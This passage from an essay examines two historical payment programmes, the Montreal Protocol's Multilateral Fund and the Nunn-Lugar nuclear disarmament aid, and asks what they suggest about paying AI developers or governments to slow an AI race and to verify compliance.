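But the fund pays outside researchers, so a company that falls behind in the race gets no compensation. The contributions are also tiny compared with the value of winning. Two older programmes come closer to what shared money would have to do in AI, because governments used them to change what other governments were willing to give up.

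### Paying countries to stop making CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the CFCs then used in refrigerators and spray cans. China and India at first refused to join, because rich countries had caused most of the damage and poorer ones would have to pay more for substitutes. If the two countries had stayed out, growing production in Asia could have cancelled out much of the reduction elsewhere.

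In 1990 the member governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Industrialised countries promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Fund pays a developing country's "incremental costs", the extra expense of complying with the treaty. If a refrigerator factory needed $2 million of new equipment that would later save it $500,000, its incremental cost would be $1.5 million. Donors and recipients each have seven seats on the Fund's executive committee, and a decision put to a vote needs a majority of each group. For larger plans, the committee pays in instalments and requires independent confirmation that the country has met its targets. In 1999, for example, it agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories in stages.

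By the early 2020s the Fund had approved projects worth about $4 billion. Developing countries had ended nearly all their production and use of CFCs by 2010, and the world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. Atmospheric measurements support the countries' own reports. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040.

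Scientists also discovered a serious violation by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced 40–60% or more of the increase to eastern China, where the Fund had paid to end production. China tightened its enforcement, and emissions fell quickly. The payments hadn't prevented cheating. Outsiders could detect it without anyone's permission, but doing so took several years.

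Money was only one reason the treaty succeeded. Members had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so staying out became costly. Chemical companies had found substitutes they could sell, and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 alarmed the public. The timing of China's and India's decisions suggests the Fund mattered, but the trade rules gave them a reason to join in the same years, and no one can fully separate the two effects.

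The main countries also had little to fear from cutting CFCs first. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that doing so would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country followed, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Racing between AI companies is a harder problem because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. A country that secretly made CFCs could earn some money but couldn't use them to dominate the others. Secret CFC production also leaves traces in the atmosphere, while a secret training run leaves no similar natural record. The Fund is a better model for helping poorer countries pay for audits and secure data centres than for persuading the leader in a race to slow down.

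### Paying a former enemy to destroy its weapons

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The new governments had little money to guard or dismantle them. US senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, persuaded Congress to let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million of its budget to help. The programme became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction and received a similar sum in many later years.

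Before a country could receive the money, the American president had to certify that it was committed to spending its own resources on dismantling weapons, keeping its arms-control agreements and letting the United States check the destruction. The recipient also had to forgo military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs. Most of the aid came as equipment and services, often from American contractors, which made it harder to divert than cash.

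Over two decades the programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic nuclear warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles. It also paid for cutting up bombers and missile submarines. Inspectors and satellites could confirm that a missile silo or a bomber no longer existed. Deactivating a warhead was a weaker result, because it meant removing the warhead from its missile, and Americans generally didn't watch Russia take the warheads apart.

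By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their nuclear warheads to Russia. American money made disarmament affordable and probably faster, but it wasn't the only reason for the decision. Ukraine had inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads, but Russia held the codes that controlled them, and keeping the warheads would have left Ukraine isolated. Ukraine also received fuel for its power stations and written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders.

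Russia might have reduced its arsenal even without American aid, because the START treaty of 1991 already required deep cuts and many of the missiles were old and expensive to maintain. Critics also argued that each dollar of aid freed a Russian dollar for new weapons. Supporters could answer that, without the aid, a bankrupt government might have left dangerous material poorly guarded for years, whatever the treaty required.

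Some of the money was wasted because the two sides didn't share enough information. The Defense Department spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of Russian rocket fuel, and then learned in 2002 that Russia had used the fuel to launch commercial satellites. The United States had relied on Russia's promise to supply the fuel and had no firm right to compensation if Russia changed its plans.

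Ukraine's experience is a harsher lesson about promises that must hold after power has shifted. While Ukraine was dismantling its missiles, each side could respond if the other stopped cooperating. The United States, for example, could withhold equipment. But the assurances about Ukraine's borders were supposed to hold after the weapons were gone. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. We can't know whether Ukraine could have used the warheads to deter this, but the case gives any government good reason to distrust an offer of money now and safety later in exchange for giving up a source of power.

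The programme also depended on Russia's weakness. As Russia became richer, it needed the aid less and objected more to American inspectors. It let the original agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining cooperation on nuclear security at the end of 2014.

Leading AI developers, by contrast, are rich and still competing. A yearly payment of $400 million would equal about 0.6% of what Anthropic raised in one round, so it couldn't buy much restraint from a company that hoped to win. An owner can also copy a trained model before deleting the original in front of inspectors, which Russia couldn't do with a missile silo. Chips and data centres are more like missiles, since inspectors can count them and watch their owner dismantle them. Compliance would therefore be easier to verify if payments were tied to hardware rather than software, but the payments would have to be far larger,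 and the recipient would still need protection against a rival that kept its own hardware.
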